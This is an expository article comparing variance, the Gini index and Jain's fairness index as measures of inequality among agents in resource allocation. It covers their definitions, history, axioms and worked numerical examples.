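# Variance, the Gini index and Jain's fairness index as measures of inequality among agents

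## Utilities, allocations and what an inequality index does

Variance, the Gini index and Jain's fairness index each express in a single number how unevenly the members of a group share something. Variance is the ordinary statistical measure of spread. Economists use the Gini index, named after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, to compare distributions of income and wealth. Jain's index comes from computer engineering, where Raj Jain and two colleagues proposed it in 1984 to judge how evenly a shared computer system serves its users. Researchers now also use all three in multi-agent resource allocation, the study of how to divide resources among competing parties, such as drivers who want the same ride requests.

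An *agent* is anyone or anything that receives a share of a resource, such as a person, a network user, a driver or a program. An *allocation* assigns resources to agents, and an agent's *utility* is the benefit it gets from its share. If three agents have utilities of 1, 2 and 6, their *utility vector* is (1, 2, 6). Its total S is 9, and its mean μ, the total divided by the number of agents n, is 3.

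An allocation is distinct from its utility vector, which lists each agent's utility under that allocation. In *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, Endriss (2010) gives an example in which three agents divide four objects, a, b, c and d. The first agent gets 10 units of utility from each object, the second values a at 5 and b at 23, and the third gets 25 units whatever happens. If the first agent takes c, the second takes a and b, and the third takes d, the vector is (10, 28, 25). If the first agent takes everything, the vector is (40, 0, 25), and the total rises from 63 to 65 although the second agent gets nothing. Endriss also states a common assumption in this field, that an agent's utility depends only on its own bundle of goods, so the vector doesn't reflect any resentment at what others received. When allocation continues over time, Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based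 Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, add up each agent's gains so far and use the running totals as the vector.

An *inequality index* is a function that maps such a vector to one real number, which Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, describes as representing the amount of inequality in the distribution. For (1, 2, 6) the variance is 4.67, the Gini index (G) is 0.37 and Jain's index (J) is 0.66. Reducing three numbers to one loses information, some of it deliberately. The vector (6, 1, 2) gets the same three values because it should not matter which agent holds which utility.

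An inequality index is more reliable for ranking allocations than for measuring how far apart they are. Lan, in the encyclopedia article *Fairness*, compares the allocations (1, 2, 3) and (1, 10, 100). Dividing the smallest share by the largest gives 0.33 and 0.01, so the first allocation looks 33 times as fair. Jain's index gives 0.86 and 0.41, so it looks about twice as fair. Both measures rank the first allocation as more equal, but they differ greatly on how much more. Cowell observes that economists mostly need an index for ranking distributions, and that they rarely argue for the Gini index over, say, its square, which ranks them identically. The choice matters when an index is added to total utility, because the size of its values then determines how much utility to give up for equality.

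### A common scale

All three indices compare one agent's utility with another's, or with the group's mean. The subtraction 6 − 1 is meaningful only if a unit of utility represents the same amount for the first agent as for the third. Philosophers and economists call this the interpersonal comparison of utility. If the third agent's units were half the size of everyone else's, the vector (1, 2, 6) would become (1, 2, 3) on a common scale. G would drop from 0.37 to 0.22 and J would rise from 0.66 to 0.86, with no change in who holds what. Multiplying the first agent's figure by 6 and the second's by 3 would instead give perfect equality, (6, 6, 6). None of these multiplications changes any agent's preferences among bundles, so those preferences alone cannot determine the right scale.

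Many economists have concluded that there is no right scale for comparing people's utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes how John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and others tried to build a "new" welfare economics without such comparisons. This left them with little more than the rule that a change is good if everybody gains, which doesn't cover most policies because most hurt someone. Questions of distribution require comparing utilities, since otherwise nobody can identify the worst-off agent. Endriss shares some of the doubt. He finds it reasonable to say that one person prefers chocolate to strawberries, but odd to say that this person likes chocolate more than another likes pumpkin pie. He still uses numerical utilities for technical convenience.

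Kumar and Yeoh avoid the difficulty by measuring quantities on a common scale. In their experiments, a driver's utility is a number of trips, a passenger group's is the rate at which the service meets its requests, and a household group's is an estimated probability of returning to homelessness. Trip counts are easy to compare, but using them as utilities relies on the doubtful claim that a trip is worth as much to one driver as to another.

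Agents who report their own valuations can manipulate the scale. *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh, 2018) gives an example with two agents and two items. The first agent values the items at 1 and 2, and the second values them at 3 and 1. A procedure that minimises the Gini index gives each agent the item it values less, so the utilities are (1, 1). If the first agent falsely reports values of ½ and 3, the procedure swaps the items, because the reported utilities are then (3, 3). The true utilities are (2, 3). The lie leaves both agents better off, but the example also shows that a Gini-minimising procedure can reward misreporting.

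### Transfers and Pareto improvements

Many functions turn a vector into a number, so economists check whether a candidate inequality index responds properly to redistribution. Under the *transfer principle*, moving utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, reduces inequality. For example, moving one unit from the third agent to the first turns (1, 2, 6) into (2, 2, 5). Moving two units gives (3, 2, 4), which also satisfies the condition. The first agent overtakes the second, but only the order of the giver and the receiver matters. Moving five units reverses their order and gives (6, 2, 1), which is as unequal as the start.

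The British economist Hugh Dalton, drawing on A. C. Pigou, gave the principle its name. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, used it to reject the average distance from the mean as a measure of inequality. Moving half a unit from the second agent to the first turns (1, 2, 6) into (1.5, 1.5, 6), but the average distance from the mean stays at 2 because both agents remain below the mean of 3. Dalton's own example was an old-age pension paid for by people just below the average income. Such a pension would not change the measure. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, satisfied the principle, as did the mean difference between pairs of incomes, from which the Gini index derives.

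Dalton's reason for the principle does not carry over to utilities, however. He wrote about income and assumed that each further pound adds less to a person's welfare than the one before, so moving a pound from rich to poor raises total welfare. When the entries of the vector are already utilities, moving a unit from the third agent to the first leaves the total at 9. Anyone who applies the principle to a utility vector must therefore hold that unequal utility is worse in itself. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, argue that the usual version of the principle may be inappropriate, given how people appear to perceive inequality.

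Dalton also acknowledged that the principle applies only where the total and the number of agents stay fixed. Even then it does not apply to every pair of distributions, because for some pairs no series of transfers leads from one to the other.

The *Pareto principle* covers a different kind of change, in which the total can grow. If some agents gain and none loses, the new allocation is better. Raising the third agent from 6 to 9 while the others stay the same is such an improvement, and judging it requires only each agent's view of its own position, with no comparison between agents. The principle is also weak. Endriss points out that giving everything to a single agent is efficient whenever that agent always wants more, since any change would leave that agent worse off.

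| Utility vector | How it relates to (1, 2, 6) | Total | Variance | G | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 6) | starting point | 9 | 4.67 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| (2, 2, 5) | one unit moves from third to first | 9 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| (1, 2, 9) | the third agent gains, nobody loses | 12 | 12.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| (1, 1, 1) | two agents lose, nobody gains | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The transfer improves all three indices and the Pareto improvement worsens all three. The last row is worse than the starting point for two agents and better for none, but every index gives it a perfect score. The same problem appears in an example from Aleksandrov and colleagues, in which Alice, Bob and Carol each take one of three hire cars. One way of handing out the cars gives everybody 8 units of utility, another gives everybody 1, and the Gini index is zero both times. The philosopher Derek Parfit's "levelling-down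 objection" is that egalitarianism finds something good in equality reached by making people worse off. A defender can reply that equality is one consideration among several. Anyone who uses an inequality index can reply in the same way, provided that the decision also takes into account how much utility there is.

### Scoring the vector whole, or measuring inequality apart

Kumar and Yeoh divide the ways of bringing fairness into multi-agent allocation into two schools. One school uses a *social welfare function*, which scores a whole utility vector for overall goodness. The simplest example is total utility, which is the same for (1, 2, 6) and (2, 2, 5). Another is the utility of the worst-off agent, which is higher for (2, 2, 5) but the same for (1, 2, 6) and (1, 2, 9), so it does not reflect the third agent's gain. A third is the product of the utilities, which economists call Nash social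 welfare after John Nash's work on bargaining. It is 12 for (1, 2, 6), 18 for (1, 2, 9) and 20 for (2, 2, 5). The product rises both with the transfer of one unit from the third agent to the first and with the Pareto improvement, so it takes account of both equality and total utility.

The other approach measures inequality separately from total utility, with variance, the Gini index or Jain's index, and then combines the two using a weight that sets how much inequality matters relative to total utility. For example, if inequality is measured with the Gini index, the utility vector (1, 2, 6) enters the decision as a total of 9 and a Gini index of 0.37.

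An inequality index can be derived from a social welfare function. Under the product, three agents with 2.29 units each score 12, the same as three agents with 1, 2 and 6 units. An equal split of 6.87 units is therefore as good as this unequal split of 9, and the 24 per cent reduction in the total serves as an index of inequality. The economist Anthony Atkinson popularised this construction in 1970. Kaplow (2002), in *Why Measure Inequality?*, thinks it a waste of effort. An analyst must choose a social welfare function and compute the level of welfare before deriving the index, and by then can already rank the options. The index also leaves out the mean, which anyone using it to make a decision must add back.

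Part of this objection does not apply to variance, G and J, since anyone can compute them without first choosing a social welfare function. The rest holds, because, as in the hire car example, an index alone cannot pick the better of two outcomes if all agents fare equally in each. The advantages of a separate index are mostly practical. In *DECAF*, a companion paper, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) train one estimator for utility and another for fairness, so that an operator can change the weight while the system runs and see how much utility and fairness each influenced a given decision. The weight is still a value judgement, though, and once it is fixed, the weighted sum scores whole vectors and is not guaranteed to respect the Pareto principle.

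*Envy-freeness* is a separate idea of fairness, under which no agent would prefer another agent's bundle to its own. Each agent judges the bundles by its own preferences, so the test needs no common scale of utility. When Alice, Bob and Carol each get 8 units of utility from their hire cars, the Gini index is zero, but Carol envies Bob because his Renault would be worth 18 to her.

### Divisors and directions

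The variance of a utility vector is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by n, as in Cowell's definition. Statisticians who estimate a variance from a sample usually divide by n − 1, which would give (1, 2, 6) a variance of 7 instead of 4.67. When the vector lists every agent, there is nothing to estimate, so n is the natural divisor.

The measures also run in different directions, which causes confusion. Variance and the Gini index fall as a vector becomes more equal, and both reach 0 when all utilities are the same. Jain's index rises with equality and reaches 1. Engineers tend to prefer the upward direction. Lan describes a family of fairness measures that run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the fairest. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) defines every fairness measure on that range, so a yes-or-no test such as envy-freeness takes the value 0 or 1. Kumar and Yeoh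 require only that a larger value mean a fairer vector, so they put a minus sign in front of the variance and the Gini index, while Jain's index needs no change.

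## Variance, the coefficient of variation and Jain's index

Variance is the average squared difference between each agent's utility and the mean. In the utility vector (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3 and the differences are −2, −1 and 3. Their squares are 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14, so the variance is 14/3, or about 4.67. Without squaring, the differences would always sum to zero. Squaring also gives large differences extra weight, so the agent with 6 accounts for half of the total absolute difference (3 out of 6) but almost two-thirds of the variance (9 out of 14).

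The variance gives a shortfall below the mean the same weight as an equal excess above it. The vectors (1, 2, 6) and (0, 4, 5) both have a total of 9. Their distances from the mean are −2, −1 and 3 for the first and −3, 1 and 2 for the second, so both have a variance of 4.67. In the first, one agent has far more than the others, while in the second, one agent has nothing. The variance alone cannot express the view that leaving an agent with nothing is worse.

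Variance is measured in squared units. If utility is a number of trips, the variance of (1, 2, 6) is 4.67 squared trips, which is hard to picture. The standard deviation is 2.16 trips, which is a large spread among drivers who average 3 trips but a negligible one among drivers who average 300. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the *coefficient of variation* (CV), which has no unit and is 0.72 here. Its square is the variance divided by the squared mean, 4.67 / 9 = 0.519.

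### From the variance to Jain's index

Jain's index (J) is the squared total of the utilities divided by n times the sum of the squared utilities. For (1, 2, 6) that is 81 / (3 × 41) = 0.659. J can be rewritten in terms of the variance because the average of the squared utilities equals μ² plus the variance. Expanding (x − μ)² into x² − 2μx + μ² and averaging over the agents shows this, since the variance is then the average square minus 2μ² plus μ², which is the average square minus μ².

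| Expression for J | Step | For (1, 2, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| S² / (n × sum of squares) | definition | 81 / 123 |
| μ² / (average square) | divide top and bottom by n² | 9 / 13.67 |
| μ² / (μ² + variance) | rewrite the average square | 9 / (9 + 4.67) |
| 1 / (1 + variance / μ²) | divide top and bottom by μ² | 1 / 1.519 |
| 1 / (1 + CV²) | definition of the CV | 0.659 |

J and the CV always rank allocations by equality in the same order, because J falls whenever the CV rises. J and the variance also give the same order when the allocations have the same mean, because μ² is then constant. The mean is the same whenever a fixed total is divided among a fixed number of agents. If the means differ, J and the variance can rank the allocations differently.

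At a fixed mean, the variance and J rank allocations identically, but J does not fall in proportion to the variance. With a mean of 3, variances of 0, 9 and 18 give J values of 1, 0.5 and 0.33, so the first nine units of variance lower J by 0.5 and the next nine by only 0.17. An objective that adds J to total utility therefore penalises each further unit of variance less than the one before, whereas an objective that subtracts the variance penalises every unit equally.

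The identity holds only if the variance is calculated by dividing by n. Dividing by n − 1 would give J = 0.56 for (1, 2, 6) instead of 0.66. In their lecture slides *Throughput Fairness Index*, Jain, Durresi and Babic state that J equals 1 / (1 + CV²) but compute the CV of (1, 3, 5) with n − 1. This gives a CV of 0.667, from which J would be 0.69. Dividing by n gives the correct values, a CV of 0.544 and a J of 0.77.

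### What the older measures lacked

Around 1980, computer network engineers mostly used yes-or-no tests of fairness. Jeffrey Jaffe called a network's traffic control fair if each user's throughput, the rate at which its data gets through, was at least as large as that of every other user with the same bottleneck. He and Kadaba Bharath-Kumar called an algorithm unfair if it left any user with zero throughput and fair otherwise. By that test, throughputs of (1, 2, 6) are fair and (0, 4, 5) are not, but the test does not measure how unequal (1, 2, 6) is.

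Other researchers had begun to measure fairness numerically, some by the variance of users' delays and others by the squared CV of those delays. In 1982, Marsan and Gerla used the min-max ratio, which is the smallest value in the network divided by the largest. For (1, 2, 6) it is 1/6.

In 1984 Raj Jain, Dah-Ming Chiu and William Hawe, engineers at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, separated two questions that these proposals had run together. One is which quantity the system should equalise, such as delay, throughput or the fraction of its demand that each user obtains. They left that to the application. The other is how to measure the equality of whatever quantity the designer has chosen, and for that they set four requirements:

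1. *Population-size independence*: the index should apply to any number of users, including two.
2. *Scale independence*: the unit of measurement should not matter.
3. *Boundedness*: the index should lie between 0 and 1, so that people can read it as a percentage.
4. *Continuity*: any slight change in the allocation should show up in the index.

All the older measures meet the requirement on population size. Variance depends on the unit of measurement, growing 10,000-fold when an analyst converts dollars to cents. The CV does not depend on the unit, but it can exceed 1, and Jain, Chiu and Hawe asked what level of fairness a CV of 359 would indicate. The min-max ratio lies between 0 and 1 but depends only on the two extreme users. It is 1/5 for both (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 5), whereas J rises from 0.77 to 0.79.

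Two of these arguments are weaker than they look. For any given number of agents, the CV has a maximum of √(n − 1), which it reaches when one agent holds everything. A CV of 359 is therefore possible only in a group of at least 128,882 agents. J never reaches 0. Its minimum is 1/n, as *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026), a paper on decentralised coordination among agents, notes in defining it. For two agents that minimum is 0.5, so a J of 0.6 is close to the worst possible result for two agents but far from it for a hundred.

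The continuity requirement is also stricter than mathematical continuity, which means only that the value does not jump. When all shares are positive, the min-max ratio is continuous in this sense, but it does not respond to small changes in shares between the smallest and the largest. No index could respond to every change and still be independent of scale, because doubling every share changes the allocation but must leave the index unchanged.

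J nevertheless became a standard tool. Mendez and Kampik list network resource allocation, load balancing in distributed systems and congestion control among its uses. It also takes little computation. A system needs only the number of agents, the sum of the amounts they received and the sum of the squares of those amounts, so it can keep two running sums instead of a list of what each agent received.

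Jain's index also works when a fair division is unequal, for example because one customer pays twice as much as another. The analyst divides each customer's share by that customer's fair share and computes J on the ratios. Jain and colleagues do this for three connections that receive 50, 30 and 50 megabits per second when a fair division, given their bottlenecks, would be 50, 10 and 10. The ratios are 1, 3 and 5, so J is 0.77.

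### Reading J as a share of the agents

If k of n agents each receive the same amount a and the others receive nothing, the total is ka and the sum of squares is ka². Jain's index is therefore J = k²a² / (n × ka²) = k/n.

Jain, Chiu and Hawe illustrated this with 20 dollars to be divided among 100 people. If everyone gets 20 cents, J is 1. If ten people get 2 dollars each and ninety get nothing, J is 0.1, and a reader can call the scheme 10 per cent fair. If twenty people get 1 dollar each, J is 0.2. The squared CV of the scheme with ten winners is 9, which most readers would find hard to interpret.

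The percentage is harder to interpret when everybody gets something. The J of 0.659 for (1, 2, 6) means that the allocation is about as unequal as one in which 1.98 of the three agents share equally and the rest get nothing, not that it is fair to 66 per cent of the agents. An equal split between two agents, (4.5, 4.5, 0), has a slightly higher J of 0.667. An engineer who follows Bharath-Kumar and Jaffe, however, would reject that split and accept (1, 2, 6).

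### The fair allocation mark

J can also be written as an average over individual agents. Jain, Chiu and Hawe defined the *fair allocation mark* as the sum of the squared utilities divided by the total utility. For (1, 2, 6) the mark is 41/9 = 4.56. Dividing each agent's utility by the mark gives 0.22, 0.44 and 1.32, which average to J = 0.659. In the example with 20 dollars the mark is 2 dollars, so ten people are at 100 per cent of the mark and ninety are at zero.

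Jain, Chiu and Hawe described the ratio of an agent's share to the mark, Q/S, as that agent's own perception of fairness, where S is the sum of utilities and Q is the sum of their squares. This interpretation is doubtful because they offered no evidence that people compare themselves with the mark, and it implies that the agent with 6 in (1, 2, 6) is 132 per cent satisfied. The mark is better justified as a threshold. If one agent gains a little and the others keep what they have, J rises when that agent is below the mark and falls when it is above. The rate of change of J with respect to agent j's utility is 2S(Q − S·x_j) / (nQ²), which is positive exactly when x_j is less than Q/S. For (1, 2, 6) the rates are 0.114, 0.082 and −0.046.

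A small increase in x_j raises the variance if x_j is above the mean μ, since the variance changes at the rate 2(x_j − μ)/n. It raises J if x_j is below μ/J, which is never less than μ because J is at most 1. A small gain by an agent between μ and μ/J therefore raises both measures, so inequality increases according to the variance and decreases according to J. In (0, 4, 5), for example, μ is 3 and μ/J is 4.56. Raising the agent with 4 to 4.5 increases the variance from 4.67 to 5.06 and J from 0.659 to 0.665.

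As one agent's utility increases and the others stay fixed, J rises to a peak and then falls. The peak occurs when the agent's utility equals the sum of the other agents' squared utilities divided by the sum of their utilities. For the first agent in (1, 2, 6), this is 40/8 = 5, and J reaches 0.867 at (5, 2, 6). For the third agent it is 5/3, so maximising J by changing only that agent's utility would mean cutting it from 6 to 1.67, which would reduce the total from 9 to 4.67.

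### How low J can go

Limiting the ratio between the largest and smallest shares also limits how low J can go. If every share is positive and the largest is at most K times the smallest, J is at least 4K/(K + 1)². For K = 3 this bound is 12/16, or 75 per cent.

The proof relies on J having a single peak as one agent's share grows, which means that its lowest value within any range lies at one end of the range. In the worst case, every agent is therefore at either the lower or the upper limit, and the worst mixture has a fraction K/(K + 1) of the agents at the lower limit. If the lower limit is 1, the mean is 2K/(K + 1) and the average square is K, so J, the squared mean divided by the average square, is 4K/(K + 1)². With K = 3, three-quarters of the agents are at the lower limit, as in (1, 1, 1, 3), whose J is 36/48 = 0.75.

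Jain, Chiu and Hawe applied the result to SNA, IBM's network architecture, which limited the number of unacknowledged data packets each user could have in transit. This limit, called the window, could vary from the number of links on the path to three times that number. In a simple model where all users share one path, throughput is proportional to the window, so J for throughput cannot drop below 0.75. Response time in the same model depends on the sum of all the windows and is the same for everyone, so J for response time is exactly 1. The index for a given network therefore depends on which quantity the analyst measures.

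Without limits, the typical value of J depends on how the shares are distributed. *The Optimization Trilemma* proves that if shares behave like independent draws from one distribution, J approaches the square of the distribution's mean divided by the mean of the squared shares as the group grows. This limit is 0.75 for shares spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and 0.5 for an exponential distribution, in which small shares are common and large ones rare. A J of 0.5 in a large system can therefore result from a process that applies the same random rule to every user.

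### Why squares and not cubes

Jain, Chiu and Hawe observed that for any exponent r above 1, the r-th power of the mean utility divided by the mean of the r-th powers of the utilities appears to satisfy all four requirements. J is the case r = 2, which they chose because of the 20-dollar example. When k of n agents share equally and the rest get nothing, the ratio equals (k/n) raised to the power r − 1, so only r = 2 gives the fraction of people who got something. With ten winners among 100 people, r = 2 gives 10 per cent and r = 3 gives 1 per cent.

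This argument is about readability, and it is less decisive than it appears. Taking the square root of the r = 3 ratio turns 1 per cent back into 10 per cent, and the (r − 1)th root restores the reading k/n for every exponent r. The choice of exponent still affects which allocations count as more equal, so choosing 2 requires some other reason.

### Five axioms and the family they generate

Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, started from general conditions on a fairness measure and worked out which formulas satisfy them. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, restate the five axioms, which apply to non-negative shares:

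1. *Continuity*: the measure does not jump as the shares change.
2. *Homogeneity*: multiplying every share by the same positive number leaves the measure unchanged, and for a single agent its size is 1.
3. *Asymptotic saturation*: when all shares are equal, adding one more agent changes the measure by a proportion that shrinks to nothing as the group grows.
4. *Irrelevance of partition*: the measure for a whole group can be built up from the measures for its parts.
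5. *Monotonicity*: with two agents, the measure falls as the gap between them widens.

Variance fails homogeneity. Partition is the most demanding axiom. For any split of the agents into two groups, the measure for everybody must equal the measure for the two group totals, treated as two agents, multiplied by an average of the measures inside the groups. The axiom does not specify the kind of average or its weights, but the result must be the same for every split.

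J passes the test once it is multiplied by n, which gives S² divided by the sum of squares. For (1, 2, 6) this is 81/41 = 1.98. If the first two agents form one group and the third forms another, the group totals are 3 and 6, and their measure is 81/45 = 1.8. The measures within the groups are 9/5 = 1.8 and 1. Their average is 1.098, using the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) with weights proportional to the squared group totals, 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the measure between groups by this average gives 1.8 × 1.098 = 1.98, the value for all three agents. Grouping the last two agents instead also gives 1.246 × 1.585 = 1.98.

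The min-max ratio cannot pass this test. Take the allocation (1, 2, 6), with the first two agents in one group and the third in another. The ratio is 0.5 between the group totals, 0.5 inside the first group and 1 inside the second. Any average of the two within-group ratios lies between 0.5 and 1, so multiplying it by the between-group ratio gives a value between 0.25 and 0.5. But the min-max ratio of the whole allocation is 0.17.

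For each suitable kind of average the axioms generate a measure. Lan and colleagues worked out the case of power functions, in which a number β fixes the exponent. In the version where the weights follow from β as well, the measure is

f(x) = sgn(1 − β) × [ Σ (x_i / S)^(1−β) ]^(1/β),

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. At β = −1 the formula becomes n times J. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread, also belongs to the family. Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-Resource Allocation*, multiply the formula by a power λ of the total, so that β sets the type of fairness and λ the emphasis on efficiency.

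Joe-Wong and colleagues point out that an equal allocation is the best one at every β except the trivial case β = 1, where all allocations score the same, but that different values of β can order unequal allocations differently. The pair of vectors that variance and J cannot separate shows how:

| β | f for (1, 2, 6) | f for (0, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| −1 (n times J) | 1.98 | 1.98 |
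| 0.5 | 2.63 | 1.99 |

At β = −2, which corresponds to cubes in the 1984 family, (0, 4, 5) is more equal than (1, 2, 6), because cubing puts most of the weight on the agent with 6. At β = 0.5 the agent with nothing matters more and the order reverses. J is the same for both vectors, so engineers who adopted it because a percentage is easy to read also accepted the judgement that the two are equally unequal.

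The axioms do not help in choosing β, and they can themselves be questioned. Tsang and Shehadeh describe asymptotic saturation as a technical condition that Lan and colleagues adopted to make the result unique, rather than a recognised principle of fairness. They also cite Violet Chen and John Hooker, who find it unclear how to judge whether an axiom as abstract as partition suits a particular application. A network operator who wants to combine regional figures into a national one has a practical reason to accept partition, but someone dividing a resource among a dozen people, with every share in view, has much less reason to.

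## The Gini index

The Gini index (G) compares agents with one another, whereas variance and Jain's index (J) compare each agent with the mean. G does not square the differences, so a gap of 4 counts twice as much as a gap of 2. G is close to 1 when one agent in a large group holds everything.

### Gaps, ranks and areas

In its pairwise form, G is the mean absolute difference between two agents' utilities divided by twice the mean utility:

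G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²μ).

The double sum covers all n² ordered pairs, so it counts each gap twice and includes n comparisons of an agent with itself, which add zero. The gaps in (1, 2, 6) are 1, 4 and 5, so the double sum is 20 and the mean over the nine pairs is 20/9. Dividing by 6, twice the mean of the three values, gives 20/54 = 10/27, or about 0.370.

A weighted sum of the agents' shares of the total gives the same number. Sort the utilities from lowest to highest, so that i is an agent's rank, and multiply each share by a weight that depends on the rank:

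G = Σ_i [(2i − n − 1) / n] × (x_i / S).

For three agents, the weights are −2/3, 0 and 2/3. The shares in (1, 2, 6) are 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, so G = 2/3 × (6/9 − 1/9) = 10/27.

G also has a geometric definition based on the *Lorenz curve*, which plots the share of total utility held by the worst-off fraction p of the agents, for every p. In (1, 2, 6), the worst-off third holds 1/9 of the total and the worst-off two-thirds hold 3/9, so the curve joins (0, 0), (1/3, 1/9), (2/3, 3/9) and (1, 1) with straight lines. If all utilities were equal, the curve would follow the diagonal. G is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal, which is 1/2. The area under the curve consists of a triangle and two trapezoids, with areas of 1/54, 4/54 and 12/54. This leaves 10/54 between the curve and the diagonal, so G = (10/54)/(1/2) = 10/27.

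The three forms agree because each multiplies an agent's share by the same weight. In the sum of gaps, the utility of the agent at rank i enters with a plus sign for each of the i − 1 agents below it and a minus sign for each of the n − i agents above it, so its net coefficient is (i − 1) − (n − i) = 2i − n − 1. Under the Lorenz curve, each agent occupies a strip of width 1/n. An agent's share raises the curve by half the share, on average, across its own strip and by the full share across each of the n − i strips to the right. The area under the curve is therefore the sum of the shares, each multiplied by (n − i + ½)/n. Because the shares add up to 1, doubling that area and subtracting it from 1 leaves a weight of (2i − n − 1)/n on each share.

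### Lorenz, Gini and Pietra

Max Otto Lorenz introduced his curve in 1905 to compare how concentrated income or wealth was at different times and places. As Pellegrino (2024) recounts in *The Gini coefficient*, Lorenz's first example was Prussian incomes in 1892 and 1901. The two curves did not cross, and the later one showed more concentration. His second example used ten incomes and produced two curves that crossed, so neither distribution was clearly more equal.

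In his 1912 book on variability, Corrado Gini proposed the *mean difference*, the average gap between all pairs of quantities, as a measure of spread. German astronomers had used the same quantity some forty years earlier to study errors of observation. Gini wrote that he learned of their work only when his own was complete. Pellegrino notes that historians cannot check this, because Gini's archive is inaccessible.

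In 1914 Gini proposed the *concentration ratio*, a measure meant to work for any distribution. His earlier indices had relied on fitting a formula to the data. Since one formula suited incomes and another suited family sizes, nobody could compare the results. Giorgi (2005), in *Reasons for a translation*, explains that he published Gini's article in English because foreign researchers could hardly find the original and the literature often misreported it.

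For each rank below the top, Gini took the fraction p of cases up to that rank and the fraction q of the total that they held. His ratio R is the sum of the differences p − q divided by the sum of the p values. For the values (1, 2, 6), p is 1/3 and then 2/3, and q is 1/9 and then 3/9, so R = (2/9 + 3/9) / 1 = 0.556. Gini proved that R equals the mean difference divided by twice the mean, when the mean difference excludes comparisons of a case with itself. He also observed that R approaches the ratio of areas in Lorenz's diagram as the number of cases grows.

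Gaetano Pietra, one of Gini's collaborators, made the link exact in 1915. He joined the points of the curve with straight lines, added up the triangle and trapezoids between these lines and the vertical axis, and subtracted 1/2, the area above the diagonal. The ratio of the remaining area to 1/2 equals the mean difference over all n² pairs, divided by twice the mean. This ratio is the G in common use today, and it equals R × (n − 1)/n. For (1, 2, 6), G is 5/9 × 2/3 = 10/27. The difference between R and G matters only in small groups.

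Scholars date the index differently. *The origins of the Gini index* (Ceriani and Verme, 2012) traces it to Gini's 1912 book and counts 13 formulations there. Pellegrino dates the concentration ratio to 1914 and credits Pietra with the present formula.

Gini preferred gaps between values to distances from an average. In the article that Giorgi published, Gini argues that distances from an average suit repeated measurements in astronomy or physics, where the average stands for a quantity that exists and the deviations are errors. Incomes do not deviate from a true value, so he asked how much they differ from each other. This argument applies only partly to allocation. Agents' utilities are not inaccurate measurements of a common value, but if a designer regards an equal split as right, the mean is a target and distance from it has a clear meaning.

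Gini and his collaborators could use the ratio to compare very different quantities. They found an R of 1.7 per cent for height among Egyptians of the Kharga oasis, 5.9 per cent for the heart rates of 263 Native American men, 46 per cent for Danish incomes and 93 per cent for Danish fortunes.

### Weights that depend on rank

The weight of an agent's share in G depends only on the agent's rank. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 6) and (2, 3, 4) both total 9, and each includes an agent with 2 units. That agent is one unit below the mean and adds 1/3 to the variance in both cases. Its share has weight 0 in G for (1, 2, 6), where it ranks in the middle, but −2/3 for (2, 3, 4), where it is the worst-off.

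For this reason G is not a sum of separate terms, one for each agent. If it were, then for a fixed total and number of agents, changing two agents' utilities would always have the same effect on G, whatever the others held. The following example, with four agents and a total of 12, shows that the effect can depend on what the others hold. Two agents with 3 units each move to 2 and 4, while the other two agents' utilities stay the same.

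| What the other two agents hold | Variance before and after | G before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 4.5 → 5.0 | 0.375 → 0.417 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.125 |

Four agents include A and B, who hold 3 units each, and A gives one unit to B. The variance rises by 0.5 whether the other two agents hold 0 and 6 or 3 each, but G rises three times as much in the second case. If the others hold 0 and 6, the gap to each of them shrinks by 1 for either A or B and grows by 1 for the other. These changes cancel out, so the sum of the gaps between pairs of agents grows only by the new gap of 2 between A and B. If the others hold 3 each, the transfer also creates four gaps of 1.

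As long as the agents keep their order and the total stays the same, the weights are constant and G is a linear function of the utilities. Plata-Pérez, Sánchez-Pérez and Sánchez-Sánchez (2012), in *An elementary characterization of the Gini index*, describe the case of three agents, where the allocations with a given G form a hexagon with one side for each of the six orders. Part of the hexagon may fall outside the region where all utilities are positive. Allocations with a given variance form a circle.

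The vectors (1, 2, 6) and (0, 4, 5) have the same G, as well as the same variance and J. The middle agent has weight 0 in G, so for three agents with a total of 9, G depends only on the gap between the top and bottom agents, which is 5 in both vectors. The gap is also 5 in (0.5, 3, 5.5), so G is again 0.370, though the variance is 4.17 instead of 4.67.

### Relative deprivation

The sociologist W. G. Runciman described relative deprivation as lacking something that one wants, sees others have and considers feasible to have. He held that the deprivation grows with the number of others who have the thing. For example, a man who misses a promotion has more people to envy if many of his colleagues are promoted. Yitzhaki (1979), in *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*, applied this idea to each unit of income, setting the deprivation from lacking a unit equal to the fraction of people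 who have it. A person's total deprivation is the sum over all the units they lack.

In (1, 2, 6), the first agent lacks the second unit, which two-thirds of the agents have, and the third to sixth units, which one-third have. Its deprivation is 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 2. The second agent lacks only the last four units, so its deprivation is 4/3, and the third agent's is 0. The average is 10/9, which equals μG, or 3 × 10/27. Yitzhaki proved that average deprivation always equals μG. He called the mean minus an agent's deprivation its *satisfaction*, which averages μ(1 − G), or 17/9 here.

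On this reading, agents compare themselves only with richer agents, so the richest agent has no deprivation, however far ahead it is. An agent's deprivation doesn't change when income moves between two agents that are both richer than it, or both poorer, as long as they stay that way.

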